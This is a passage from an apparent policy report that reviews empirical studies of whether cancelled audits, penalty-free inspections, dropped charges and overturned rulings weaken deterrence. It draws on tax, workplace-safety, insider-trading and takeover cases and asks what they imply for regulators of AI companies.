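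In terms of the expected-cost formula, HOPE pushed *d*, *a* and *s* towards 1 and kept *S* small. If behaviour were very sensitive to whether authorities follow through, the HOPE group should have done clearly better than the group on ordinary probation. The trial is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, that occasional failures to follow through weaken deterrence less than the certainty principle suggests. Ordinary probation also involves sanctions, so the trial compared reliable enforcement with less reliable enforcement and did not test what happens when enforcement collapses. Drug dependence may also make probationers less able to respond to incentives than most people. The evaluators warned against treating the result as conclusive for every programme of this kind.

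### What managers say they would do

Some studies survey managers, who more closely resemble the people who run AI companies. Klepper and Nagin (1989), in *Tax Compliance and Perceptions of the Risks of Detection and Criminal Prosecution*, surveyed 163 students in an evening master's course in public management. Their average age was 35, and nearly all were or had been middle managers. They read about a plumber who earned $35,000 in wages, which his employer reported to the tax authority, and additional income from private jobs. For cases in which he hid 25%, 50% or 90% of the private income, they estimated the chance that the authority would catch at least half of the hidden amount and the chance of criminal prosecution if it did. They also said how likely they would be to do the same, and then answered similar questions about inflated charitable deductions.

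Willingness to cheat on taxes fell as the perceived risk of detection rose, and the perceived risk of prosecution was itself a powerful deterrent. Since prosecution comes after detection, this is evidence that the later steps matter too, at least to people with professional careers to lose. A reversal that made prosecution look futile could therefore weaken deterrence considerably. However, Klepper and Nagin had also conjectured that many taxpayers would refuse any gamble that carried some chance of prosecution. For them, deterrence would weaken only if that chance fell to zero, so a fall from 40% to 10% would change nothing.

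The survey also gives a little evidence on how experience changes perceived risk. Respondents who had been audited in the previous five years put the chance of detecting hidden private income about six percentage points higher than others did. Their estimates for inflated charitable deductions did not differ. Klepper and Nagin had not predicted whether an audit would raise or lower the perceived risk, because an audit that misses evasion could lower it. They mention an earlier study in which audited people were more inclined to evade tax in future.

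All of this evidence concerns personal taxes and stated intentions. In a companion paper, *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Certainty and Severity of Punishment Revisited*, Klepper and Nagin acknowledged that studies which interview the same people repeatedly had generally found that the certainty and severity of formal punishment had little effect. Those studies found that informal sanctions, upbringing and moral beliefs mattered more. One-off surveys are vulnerable to reverse causation, because people who have offended without being punished tend to report both more offending and a lower perceived risk. But Klepper and Nagin also criticized the repeated surveys, partly because people's perceptions of risk are unstable and may change before they offend.

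Morality plays an even larger role in surveys about corporate offences. In Paternoster and Simpson's (1996) study, which used short fictional cases of corporate crime, the threat of sanctions deterred respondents with weak moral objections but hardly mattered to those with strong ones. In *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (2007), Simpson and colleagues found that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on how likely the US managers they sampled thought they were to offend. The managers' answers depended instead on how they judged the ethics of the act and what they expected to happen if they were linked to the misconduct but not formally sanctioned. Legal threats seemed to work indirectly, by influencing those two things.

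This is encouraging for residual deterrence, because the consequences of being linked to misconduct are part of the process cost. It also suggests that a reversal might do harm even if nobody's estimate of the legal risk changes. If managers base their ethical judgments partly on the law, an annulment they see as vindication could make the conduct seem acceptable.

### The nursing-home test

*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) is the most direct test of the expected-cost model on companies, and it used data on actual compliance. Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes between 1988 and 1990. Inspectors had just rated each home against 31 new federal standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. The executives estimated the chance that the federal and state governments would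 discover serious breaches, the chance of each of five sanctions if the breaches continued, and how bad each sanction would be. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence.

Braithwaite and Makkai chose the setting to maximize the chance of finding a deterrent effect. The homes had about 40 employees on average and few middle managers, so the person who perceived the risk could usually act on it. The compliance data were also unusually reliable, with independent nurses' ratings closely matching the inspectors'.

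The model still did not predict compliance. Each executive's total expected cost, calculated by multiplying the three estimates for each sanction and adding the results, had a correlation of 0.02 with compliance as rated by the executives and −0.01 as rated by the government. Perceived severity and the perceived chance of a sanction after detection did no better. Only the perceived chance of detection by the *state* government predicted compliance, with a correlation of about 0.1 that disappeared in the full model.

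The model worked no better for executives who owned their nursing homes, for profit-making homes, for people who said they thought about sanctions, or for people with little belief in the standards. Braithwaite and Makkai also grouped the standards by how much compliance cost. Excluding state detection, 174 further tests produced five significant effects, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance. The 30% threshold cannot explain the model's failure either, because the executives put the chance of federal detection at 76% on average, well inside the range where perceived risk mattered to the young offenders.

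This study is not conclusive. Some executives admitted they were guessing at the probabilities. The costs of compliance were rough estimates, and the study did not measure reputational harm. The homes were also undergoing their first inspection under the new standards, and the interviews took place before any formal enforcement, so the executives had seen no federal sanction succeed or fail. The study can show that perceived risk did not correlate with compliance, but it can't show how executives would have reacted to a surprise.

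Interviews with managers suggest one reason for the failure. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, the criminologist Sally Simpson reported that managers generally did not think in terms of deterrence when they made ethical choices at work. When they did consider legal sanctions, they thought of offences such as embezzlement, bribery and theft by employees, not offences committed on the company's behalf, which would mostly be what concerns regulators of AI companies.

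The wider literature also offers little support for punishment alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 58 studies of corporate deterrence, grouped interventions into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not consistently across types of study. The review favoured combining methods, as in Braithwaite's approach, which starts with dialogue. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the review and was struck by how many useful studies it had found, but conceded that most of its tests had limits. If combinations work best, the loss of one fine should matter less where inspections, licensing and other regulators remain in place.

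### From street offenders to executives

Like young offenders, executives probably lower their estimate of the risk of punishment when misconduct goes unpunished, and do so more readily if they have little experience to go on. The size of the effect almost certainly differs between the two groups, because a teenager learns from whether the police caught him, while a company's lawyers read the judgment and can tell a jurisdictional defect from an acquittal.

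The second step, from changed expectations to changed conduct, is more doubtful. Braithwaite had once argued, with Gilbert Geis, that punishment should deter companies better than individuals because corporate crime is calculated and rarely impulsive. His own nursing-home data did not support this. Executives have more to lose than most street offenders, which can matter. Loughran and colleagues cite research in Milwaukee in which arrest deterred domestic violence among suspects who were married and employed but increased it among those who were neither. On balance, a reversal seems likely to change executives' expectations more than their conduct, and large companies, where people below the top make many of the decisions, may respond less than a small nursing home would.

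It may also matter whom the sanction threatened. Braithwaite and Makkai urged later researchers to ask managers separately about punishment of the company and punishment of themselves, and to count damage to reputation in both cases. A fine on a company may never have worried the people who made the risky decision, so annulling it would change little for them. A dismissal affects an executive personally, even if it is reversed within days.

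## Behaviour after cancelled audits, penalty-free inspections and dropped charges

Tax agencies, safety inspectors and prosecutors often drop cases, and researchers have used their records to study how people behaved afterwards. These studies cover real conduct with real consequences, but authorities don't drop cases at random. People who escape a penalty are more likely to be innocent than people who receive one, so the two groups might have behaved differently whatever the authority did.

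### Tax claims that the agency cancelled

The closest equivalent to a reversed sanction comes from Italian tax audits. After auditing a return, the revenue agency sends a notice claiming additional tax. The taxpayer can accept the claim, negotiate, challenge it in a tax court or ask the agency to correct a mistake. If the agency agrees it was wrong, it cancels the claim and formally declares the taxpayer compliant on that point.

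Economists analysed the agency's records for 528,540 self-employed people and sole proprietors in Lombardy, Lazio and Sicily between 2007 and 2011. The agency audited about 4% of them. Most of these people had one audit of one return, and the agency cancelled its claim in 10.8% of those cases.

The agency chooses whom to audit, so audited and unaudited people may differ from the start. The economists therefore matched each audited taxpayer with unaudited people of the same sex, industry, province, age group and income bracket. They then compared how reported income changed in the two groups, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose an audited shopkeeper's reported income rises from €30,000 to €31,000, while that of similar unaudited shopkeepers falls from €30,000 to €28,500 in a recession. The estimated effect of the audit is the difference between the two changes, €2,500. The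 method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the audits. That seems reasonable here, because their incomes moved in parallel before the audits, and the economists found no effect when they pretended the audits had happened earlier.

After an audit, reported income rose on average by about €2,500 a year, or 8.4%, and by more when the agency had claimed more tax. It did not rise detectably when the claim was cancelled.

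The economists suggest that taxpayers learn from a cancelled claim that the agency is willing to audit them, but also that its inspectors make serious mistakes, and that these lessons have opposing effects. For example, if a taxpayer's estimate of the chance of an audit doubled from 4% to 8%, but their estimate of the chance that an audit would catch them halved from 80% to 40%, their perceived risk of being caught would stay at 3.2%.

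If that explanation is right, cancelling the claim removed the audit's deterrent effect but did no further damage, because these taxpayers reported about as much as similar people who had never been audited. The process alone did not improve their conduct, but it only required them to fill in a form and supply some information, which is far less burdensome than years of litigation.

In these cases the agency admitted the mistake. A taxpayer who defeats the agency in court might learn something different, but the records don't include the outcomes of court cases. The agency estimates that it loses 35% of them at least in part. The study counted everyone who went to court as having a positive claim against them, so the group whose reported income rose probably includes some people who eventually won. Many of them would still have been waiting for a judgment in 2011, because these disputes can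 last for years.

Audits raised reported income most among people who had reported the least, but lowered it by about €15,200 in the top tenth. Slemrod and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in Minnesota, where high-income taxpayers reported less after receiving a letter that said they would be audited. Their main explanation was that wealthy people, who often have professional advisers, see an audit as a negotiation that starts from the income they report and may not uncover everything. If so, even a successful oversight action might not deter a company with good lawyers. The Italian data could not be used to test this explanation. High earners may also have been more honest to begin with, but that would explain a smaller rise, not a fall.

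### Audits that find nothing

An American study found a worse result, with people reporting less income after audits that brought no penalty. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,453 self-employed people whose 2007 returns the US tax authority had audited with 6,922 whose returns it had not. Among those the auditors found owed nothing more, reported taxable income was about 15% lower after one year than it would have been without the audit, and 21% lower after three. Among those found to owe more tax, it was about 64% higher after one year and 44% higher after three.

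These audits resemble reversed sanctions less than the Italian audits do, because the tax authority never demanded more tax from the people it cleared. The study also classified people by what the examiner recommended, so anyone who later won an appeal still counted as owing tax. Only about 2% of audited taxpayers appealed or went to court.

There are several reasons why people cleared by an audit might report less income afterwards, and only some of them involve worse conduct:

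- They may have been honest but overcautious, and learned from the audit that they had been overpaying. Their later returns would then be lower but more accurate.
- They may have been cheating, and learned that an audit could miss it. Laboratory experiments with ineffective audits produced this reaction.
- They may have resented being investigated when they had done nothing wrong, and lost some of their willingness to pay.
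- They may have assumed that the authority would not audit them again soon.

Beer and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations was correct, but they noted that most of the audits were still open when people began filing their next return. Many taxpayers therefore reduced their reported income before they knew the result, so neither relief at being cleared nor confidence in having fooled the auditor can explain much of the fall in the first year. Resentment could explain it, as could some difference between the groups that the matching missed.

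Such differences are hard to rule out because no study can match people on honesty, which only an audit reveals. The researchers did match cleared taxpayers and those who owed tax with separate groups of unaudited taxpayers, using the authority's risk scores, past income and profitability. This improved on an earlier British study by Gemmell and Ratto, which found a similar pattern but compared both groups with the same unaudited taxpayers.

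The Italian result has the same problem. If most people with cancelled claims were already declaring everything, their reported income would have stayed the same even if the audit had frightened them. The lack of a rise is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the cancellation destroyed deterrence. Honesty alone doesn't explain the American fall, because it would produce no change.

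If an AI company cut back on safety testing after a regulator cleared it, any of these could be the cause. A researcher would have to look at what the company stopped doing to tell them apart.

Beer and colleagues later compared face-to-face and postal audits, using data on about 380,000 self-employed Americans. Face-to-face audits that began before people filed their next return raised the tax they reported by 42% over two years, while equally early postal audits lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. That fits the idea that a burdensome process deters more than a light one. In a survey, most people who had gone through a postal audit said they hadn't been audited. But postal audits that began after the next return raised reported tax by 26% in the following year, compared with about 21% for equally late face-to-face audits. The burden of the process can't explain why the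 timing mattered so much. The published results also don't separate people who owed tax from people who didn't, so part of the advantage of face-to-face audits may be that they find more.

### Safety inspections with and without penalties

Workplace safety inspections provide evidence about how companies behave when the risk is harm to people instead of lost revenue. In the United States, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or an equivalent state agency visit workplaces, identify violations and can impose fines. Inspections that end without a fine show the effect of the inspection process alone, although they are not reversed actions.

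Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, studied Pennsylvania manufacturers between 1998 and 2005. In the two years after an inspection with a penalty, injuries that kept workers off work fell by an average of 19 to 24% a year. Inspections without penalties had no such effect. The researchers found the effect only in workplaces with 20 to 250 employees, a range that excludes the leading AI companies. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The declining effects of OSHA inspections*, had also found that inspections with penalties worked better than those without, though the effect of inspections overall had weakened by the 1990s.

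Penalties seem to improve safety beyond the specific problems an inspector finds. In *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, an earlier study of Pennsylvania by the same group, inspections with penalties also reduced types of injury that no safety standard covered, possibly because a fine gets managers to pay attention to safety as a whole. In a separate paper, Mendeloff and Gray (2005) add that a penalty's effect on a company's expectations probably depends on whether the penalty is larger or smaller than the company expected. A manager who expected a heavy fine and received none might therefore worry less after an inspection than before it.

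Evidence from California appears to contradict this. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces it had not chosen. Levine told a congressional subcommittee that inspections had reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with signs that the improvement lasted at least five years. These figures are averages for all the inspections, whether or not they led to a penalty.

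Toffel was surprised that the effect was so strong when the fines were so small. In *The evidence is in*, a trade-press article, he puts the average OSHA penalty at about $500 or $600. He points out that inspectors also show managers problems they are then obliged to fix, and describe how other companies have solved them. On that view, much of the benefit of an inspection would remain even if a court later cancelled the fine, because the company would still know about the hazard and might already have fixed it.

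But the results from Pennsylvania and California may be compatible. If half of the Californian inspections had led to a penalty, and those had reduced injuries by 19% while the rest had no effect, the average reduction would be 9.5%. The published averages can't show whether that happened.

Each study also has a different weakness. Inspectors fine companies that have hazards to remove, so a workplace that receives no penalty may have had little room to improve, just like an honest taxpayer. OSHA also often inspects workplaces after an accident, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway. Random selection avoids this second problem, but the Californian study was not a full experiment. Department of Labor reviewers rated its evidence as moderate, noting that the researchers didn't know exactly which workplaces had been in the agency's lottery and had to find their own comparison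 group.

A larger federal programme, which did assign inspections by lottery, produced less certain results. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, however, the reduction was only 3% for workplaces chosen for inspection, or 4% for those OSHA actually inspected. This reduction fell just short of statistical significance, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work. The smaller figures may be too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years.

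The federal study relied on injuries that companies reported themselves, and an inspection can lead a company to keep better records. Levine notes, for example, that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An AI company under scrutiny may likewise report more incidents only because it has started counting them properly.

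Wider reviews don't settle whether the penalty is necessary. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, combined 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces, although results varied greatly between studies. They report that high penalties seem to make inspections more effective and low ones don't. They warn against generalizing, however, because authorities may need penalties only for companies that ignore the inspector's first letter. An older review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, found the effect of fines uncertain and the evidence poor.

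Schubert and colleagues cite two studies that matter for companies with more than one regulator. In one, companies that had broken the rules in one US state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. In the other, inspecting one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. If companies respond this locally to enforcement, the reversal of one regulator's action might make an AI company less careful only where that regulator operates.

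The federal programme also shows that reducing a penalty need not weaken deterrence. Johnson and colleagues explain in an appendix that companies could appeal OSHA's fines, and that the agency often reduced them if the company fixed the problem immediately. A company that expects this has a reason to act quickly. An annulment for lack of jurisdiction gives no such incentive, because the company gets its money back whether or not it fixed the original problem.

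### When dropping a case reduces offending

In all of these studies, cases that ended without a penalty had at best the same effect as cases that ended with one. Research on minor crime found the opposite. Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2023), in *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, studied people accused of nonviolent misdemeanours in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. A prosecutor decides early on whether to pursue each case, and some prosecutors are more lenient than others. Chance largely determined which prosecutor handled a case, so the researchers could compare similar defendants who faced lenient and strict prosecutors.

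The comparison applies to borderline cases, which a lenient prosecutor would drop and a strict one would pursue. Dropping these cases more than halved the defendants' likelihood of facing a new criminal complaint within two years. A later policy of normally not prosecuting such offences also seems to have reduced further trouble with the law.

Defendants who escaped prosecution did not offend more, which contradicts a simple expected-cost calculation. The police had already caught everyone in the study, so the defendants differed mainly in whether they were prosecuted, and those who weren't should have concluded that the risk was low. The likely explanation is that prosecution creates a criminal record, since dropping the case helped people without one the most. A record can make it harder to find work, and someone with fewer honest ways to earn a living has less to lose from another offence.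 In Becker's terms, prosecution raised the expected cost of crime but also made the alternatives less attractive, and the second effect was larger.

The same mechanism seems unlikely to affect a large AI company. Investors and customers don't usually abandon a company over one minor violation, and it can continue its legitimate business while it pays a fine. The mechanism is more plausible for a small company that depends on a few cautious customers. If an accusation drives them away, the company might turn to customers who care less about safety. It could also apply to individuals, since a researcher or executive whom careful employers will no longer hire may end up working for a careless one.

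Even where the mechanism applies, it supports dropping weak or minor cases early but gives little reason to welcome a reversal. The Suffolk County prosecutors dropped cases before the defendants had suffered most of the harm of prosecution. A company that wins on appeal has already been through the investigation, the publicity and years of litigation, and any customers or staff who left because of them may not come back. The study also provides little evidence about onlookers, because its main comparison covers only the defendants. Dropping a case against a famous company attracts much more attention than letting a first-time shoplifter go, and competitors may draw conclusions from it even if the company does not reoffend.

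## Insider trading after an appeals court overturned two convictions

Authorities choose which cases to drop, so people who escape a penalty may differ from people who don't. This is much less of a problem when studying a US appeals court ruling from December 2014. The ruling overturned two insider trading convictions and also changed the risk of punishment for traders who had nothing to do with the case. Researchers studied what those traders did next, so their evidence is about general deterrence.

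### The Newman ruling and its aftermath

Todd Newman and Anthony Chiasson managed portfolios at two hedge funds. Employees of Dell and NVIDIA leaked the companies' earnings before publication, and the figures passed from analyst to analyst until they reached the two men, three or four steps from the source. Newman's trades earned his fund about $4 million, and Chiasson's earned his about $68 million. A jury convicted both men in December 2012, and the judge sentenced Newman to 54 months in prison and Chiasson to 78.

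In *United States v. Newman* (2014), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court just below the US Supreme Court, reversed the two convictions and ordered the charges permanently dismissed. Under a 1983 Supreme Court precedent, trading on a tip is illegal only if the insider leaked the information for personal benefit. The Second Circuit held that prosecutors must also prove that the trader knew about the benefit. It also narrowed the meaning of "benefit". Giving information to a friend or relative no longer counted unless the insider stood to gain money or something similarly valuable in return, according to *Insider Trading Update* (2016), a note by the law firm Patterson Belknap.

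*Here's What the Supreme Court Insider Trading Ruling Means for Hedge Funds* (Wieczner, 2016) reports that the appeals court's decision invalidated charges in more than a dozen other cases. Law360's *Newman Sends Insider Trading Shock Waves Beyond SDNY* reports that at least 18 defendants across the country cited the decision when asking courts to dismiss claims.

The new rule lasted about two years. In 2015, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, declined to follow it in the case of Bassam Salman, a grocer who had traded on information from his brother-in-law, a Citigroup banker. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Salman's conviction in December 2016, ruling that a gift of information to a relative or friend who trades on it is enough of a benefit. In a later case against the hedge fund manager Mathew Martoma, a dissenting judge on the Second Circuit complained that the majority had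 overruled *Newman* without convening the full court. These decisions restored most, but not all, of the old law. The Supreme Court noted that Salman's case did not raise the question of what a trader as remote as Newman had to know. Prosecutors also could not try Newman and Chiasson again, because the dismissal of their charges was permanent.

Pierce (2023), in *Capital-Market Effects of Tipper-Tippee Insider Trading Law*, treats the ruling as a *natural experiment*, meaning an event that changes conditions for some people and not others, roughly at random. The ruling surprised nearly everyone, so traders had not adjusted to it in advance. It was binding only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, so researchers can compare traders there with traders elsewhere. Because later courts largely undid the ruling, they can also check whether behaviour changed back.

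The ruling made traders who were caught less likely to be convicted, but it didn't change the penalties for insider trading or make suspicious trades harder to spot. Nagin found hardly any evidence about how much the chance of conviction after being caught affects deterrence.

### Share prices before mergers

A company that buys another usually pays well above the market price, so anyone who knows about the deal in advance can profit by buying the target's shares. Their purchases push the price up. Patel (2019), in *Does Insider Trading Law Change Behavior?*, used this *run-up* to measure insider trading. If the market is flat in the weeks before a merger announcement, and a target's share that normally moves with the market rises from $50 to $51.25, the run-up is 2.5%.

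Patel compared mergers announced before and after the Newman ruling and found that the average run-up was more than three times as high afterwards. In a summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, he says the difference persisted after he accounted for news stories that had predicted the deals. The effect was strongest just after the ruling and then faded, which he thinks was probably due to later court decisions.

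Other data show a similar pattern. *A rundown of merger target run-ups* (Dutordoir, Vagenas-Nanos and colleagues) covers US mergers between 1985 and 2018. In its sample, the average run-up over the 20 trading days before an announcement was 2.5% in 2014, 7.0% in 2015 and 2.2% in 2016.

The fall in 2016 is hard to attribute to the Supreme Court's ruling in Salman's case, which came only that December. Traders may have taken the Ninth Circuit's decision as a warning, or expected the Supreme Court to side with prosecutors. But Patterson Belknap recalls that when the Court agreed to hear the case, some observers expected it to extend the Newman rule nationwide. Chance may also have played a part. Each yearly average covers only 60 to 80 mergers, and the run-up had jumped from 1.9% in 2007 to 8.3% in 2008, during the financial crisis, without any similar weakening of the law.

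Run-ups can also have innocent causes, since skilled investors sometimes guess which companies will attract a bid. Still, several studies link them to the law and its enforcement:

- Dutordoir and colleagues found that the median run-up fell from about 10% in the 1980s to 2% after 2010. The downward trend disappeared once they accounted for four occasions on which the US tightened its rules or their enforcement.
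- Del Guercio, Odders-White and Ready (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Enforcement Intensity*, found smaller run-ups when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, enforced the law more intensively.
- In *How the Misappropriation Theory Affects the Amount of Insider Trading* (2024), the law professor Fernan Restrepo examined a 1997 Supreme Court decision that made more people liable for insider trading. Before it, the average run-up was 7 percentage points smaller than the price jump at the announcement. Afterwards it was 9 points smaller.

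Patel's result is good evidence that insider trading increased after the ruling. The exact multiple matters less, because the base is low and a few unusual deals could change it considerably.

### Hedge funds inside the court's territory

Pierce's study is more convincing because it compares traders who were subject to the ruling with traders who weren't. It measures how well US hedge funds picked stocks, using the reports that large investors file on their shareholdings. A fund scores well if the shares it buys tend to rise when the company next announces its earnings, and the shares it sells tend to fall. A fund with advance knowledge of the earnings would score well, but so would one with excellent analysts.

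After the ruling, hedge funds based in the Second Circuit became much better at trading shares in companies also based there. Their performance in these shares declined significantly once later decisions undid the ruling. Pierce found no improvement where the old legal risk remained, even when the same funds traded shares in companies elsewhere. The advantage appeared only in local companies and only while the ruling stood, which is hard to explain by better analysts or a change in investment fashion.

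Pierce's earlier dissertation, *Insider Trading Enforcement and the Private Information Environment* (2020), also found signs that the prices of local shares reflected earnings news faster during this period, as they would if the news were leaking.

Other investors seem to have noticed. Compared with companies outside the Second Circuit, local companies saw several changes in how their shares traded:

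- Daily trading volume, the number of shares that change hands, fell by 8.9–9.8%.
- The *bid-ask spread* widened by 2.6–3.3%. This is the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the higher price at which they will sell it. Dealers widen it to protect themselves when they suspect that some customers know more than they do. The change was small: a gap of 10 cents would have grown by about a third of a cent.
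- *Price impact*, which is how far trading moves the price, rose by 7.9–8.5%.

Hedge funds based elsewhere also cut their trading in these shares by about 12%. Pierce concludes that markets can partly correct for insider trading when the law is weak, because suspicion makes it more expensive to trade. This resembles the informal reactions that might restrain a company after it defeats a regulator. But wider spreads raised costs for honest traders too, and they did not eliminate the local funds' advantage.

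Hedge funds became bolder only in places where the legal risk had fallen. If traders had simply concluded that the government was weak, funds in Chicago or San Francisco should have become bolder too. When one regulator loses in court, well-advised companies might likewise become bolder only toward that regulator and remain careful about the others.

Neither Patel nor Pierce observed insider trading directly, and Pierce's published abstract refers only to "plausible insider trading". Some of the additional trading may have been legal while the ruling stood. The studies therefore show that traders responded to a lower risk of conviction, but not necessarily that more of them were willing to break the law.

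Even so, the result suggests that the ordeal of being prosecuted has limits as a deterrent. Newman and Chiasson spent almost three years as defendants before they won, so other traders knew that prosecution was hard even on someone who was eventually cleared. That knowledge did not stop insider trading from rising after the ruling. The ruling probably also made prosecution less likely, so traders had less reason to fear the ordeal.

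### Losing a case and losing a power

An authority that loses a case because its evidence was weak can bring a stronger one under the same law, unless the ruling also took away the legal power it relied on. The Newman ruling overturned two convictions and also limited prosecutors' power by raising the standard of proof for every similar prosecution in three states. In the expected-cost formula, this lowered *s*, the probability that an action survives, for a whole class of cases. Other traders gained nothing from the reversal of Newman's own conviction, so it was presumably the change in the law that affected their behaviour.

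An SEC defeat in 2005 comes closer to a simple lost case. Since 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure has prohibited companies from giving important information to selected investors and analysts before the public gets it. The SEC sued the software company Siebel Systems because its finance chief had sounded more optimistic in private meetings than the company had in public. Investors at the meetings promptly bought shares, and the price rose 8%. A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit, finding that the private remarks had the same substance as the public ones.

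The rule did not change, and trial judges' decisions don't bind other courts. The trade magazine Treasury & Risk (2005) reported that lawyers expected the decision to have little effect on companies, partly because it did not come from an appeals court.

The lawyers appear to have been wrong. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) measured how much share prices moved when stock analysts published forecasts or recommendations. If managers tell analysts more in private, analysts' reports should contain more news and so move prices more. In the year after the decision, the price movement associated with these reports grew by 0.09 percentage points a day, about an eighth of the movement associated with companies' own announcements. The increase was larger when analysts mentioned a recent meeting with management. There was no significant increase for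 foreign companies that were traded in the US but exempt from the rule.

*Did the Siebel Systems Case Limit the SEC's Ability to Enforce Regulation Fair Disclosure?* (Allee, Bushee and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from investors' trades. Before the rule, institutions that trade frequently tended to sell shares ahead of large falls in earnings. They stopped after the rule took effect and started again after the Siebel decision.

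One defeat may have mattered so much because companies had no earlier court rulings on the rule to guide them. The SEC had settled all six of its previous cases under it. This fits the prediction that a surprising loss changes expectations most when there are few precedents.

The judge also gave companies some guidance by criticizing the SEC for reading too much into the finance chief's choice of words. Ali and colleagues interviewed three lawyers about the decision. One had since told clients to "kind of relax", because they no longer had to fear the SEC would seize on their tone of voice. Another doubted that companies saw the decision as permission to take big risks. In a survey of 76 law firm partners, respondents thought the decision had affected hints and tone more than explicit statements. Managers seem to have changed their behavior mostly in ways the judge had declared safe, so even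 this loss reduced the SEC's power somewhat in practice.

Neither case shows what happens after a reversal on narrow procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, when the authority can still bring its next case under the same rule. The effect should be smaller, but we can't estimate from these studies how much smaller. A ruling that an authority has no jurisdiction, like the one that annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI, is closer to *Newman*, because the authority can't fix the problem by preparing its next case better.

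### How deterrence recovered

After both defeats, behaviour eventually returned to roughly its old level. Later courts restored most of the law after Newman, while after Siebel the SEC resumed enforcing a law that hadn't changed. Ali and colleagues found that the additional private disclosure lasted about four years and faded after September 2009, when the SEC brought what they count as its first case under the rule since the defeat. Allee counts two cases in between, but neither led to a significant penalty.

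The timing helps separate the effect of the court defeat from the effect of the SEC's reduced enforcement. Ali and colleagues detected the increase in the four months after the decision, before companies could have known that the SEC would reduce enforcement. The average increase over the full four years was about twice as large as in the first year, as one would expect if companies gradually noticed the lack of enforcement. But the period includes the financial crisis, when share prices swung widely for other reasons, and calmer markets could also explain some of the decline after 2009. Ali and colleagues call renewed enforcement only a likely explanation for that decline.

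These recoveries are some evidence against lasting counter-deterrence. Traders and managers took advantage of the lower risk, and most seem to have stopped when it rose again. Resentment would probably have faded more slowly. However, these studies hardly test defiance theory, because most of the people in them had never been punished.

Recovery also depended on a steady supply of cases. Salman's case was already in the courts when the Second Circuit decided *Newman*, so the Supreme Court had an early chance to correct the law. The SEC could also look for cases across thousands of listed companies to show that its rule still had force. An AI regulator that oversees a handful of companies and has made one or two decisions could wait much longer for a suitable case, and the companies might release several generations of models in the meantime.

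## Company leaders who survive attempts to remove them

The traders and managers in the last section changed their behaviour after watching other people's cases. Company leaders who survive an attempt to remove them were targets themselves, so their later behaviour is evidence about specific deterrence. Shareholders or would-be buyers made most of these attempts, so they are not strictly oversight actions. But researchers can study hundreds of them, whereas boards rarely dismiss a chief executive and then reinstate them.

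The attempts take three main forms. In a *hostile takeover bid*, an outsider offers to buy the company's shares against its managers' wishes. In a *proxy contest*, or proxy fight, dissident shareholders nominate their own candidates for the board and ask other shareholders to vote for them. A *vote-no campaign* is weaker, because the directors run unopposed and campaigners can only ask shareholders to withhold their votes in protest. In the years that researchers studied, the rules at most US companies let an unopposed director stay on with just a few votes.

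### After the attempt fails

Chief executives often lose their jobs even when a takeover bid fails. *Active investors and management turnover following unsuccessful control contests* (Denis and Serrano, 1996) found that 34% of companies that survived control contests between 1983 and 1989 changed their top manager within two years. *The Disciplinary Role of Failed Takeover Attempts* (Liu, 2016) found a two-year rate of 41% for 389 failed bids between 1985 and 2008. The annual rate was about 18%, compared with 8.8% at the same companies in the five years before the bid. The two-year rate is also close to the rate after successful takeovers, which earlier studies put at more than 40%.

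These departures depended heavily on who else owned shares. In Denis and Serrano's sample, they were concentrated in poorly performing companies where an outside investor, known as a *blockholder*, had bought a large stake. Managers of companies without a blockholder typically kept their jobs, even if the company had done badly and they had fought off the bid in ways that reduced the company's value. Liu also found that new blockholders helped to force out chief executives after failed bids. Liu did not count the original bidder as a blockholder, so chief executives could still face removal after the bidder gave up.

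A later dismissal shows that the attempt eventually succeeded, but it doesn't show whether surviving leaders behaved differently. Some evidence suggests that they did. In Liu's study, 23.7% of companies that received a takeover bid announced a restructuring while the bid was still open, compared with 9.5% of similar companies that had received no bid. The targets that restructured were 17% less likely to change their chief executive afterwards. Managers could apparently protect themselves by making some of the changes a new owner would have made.

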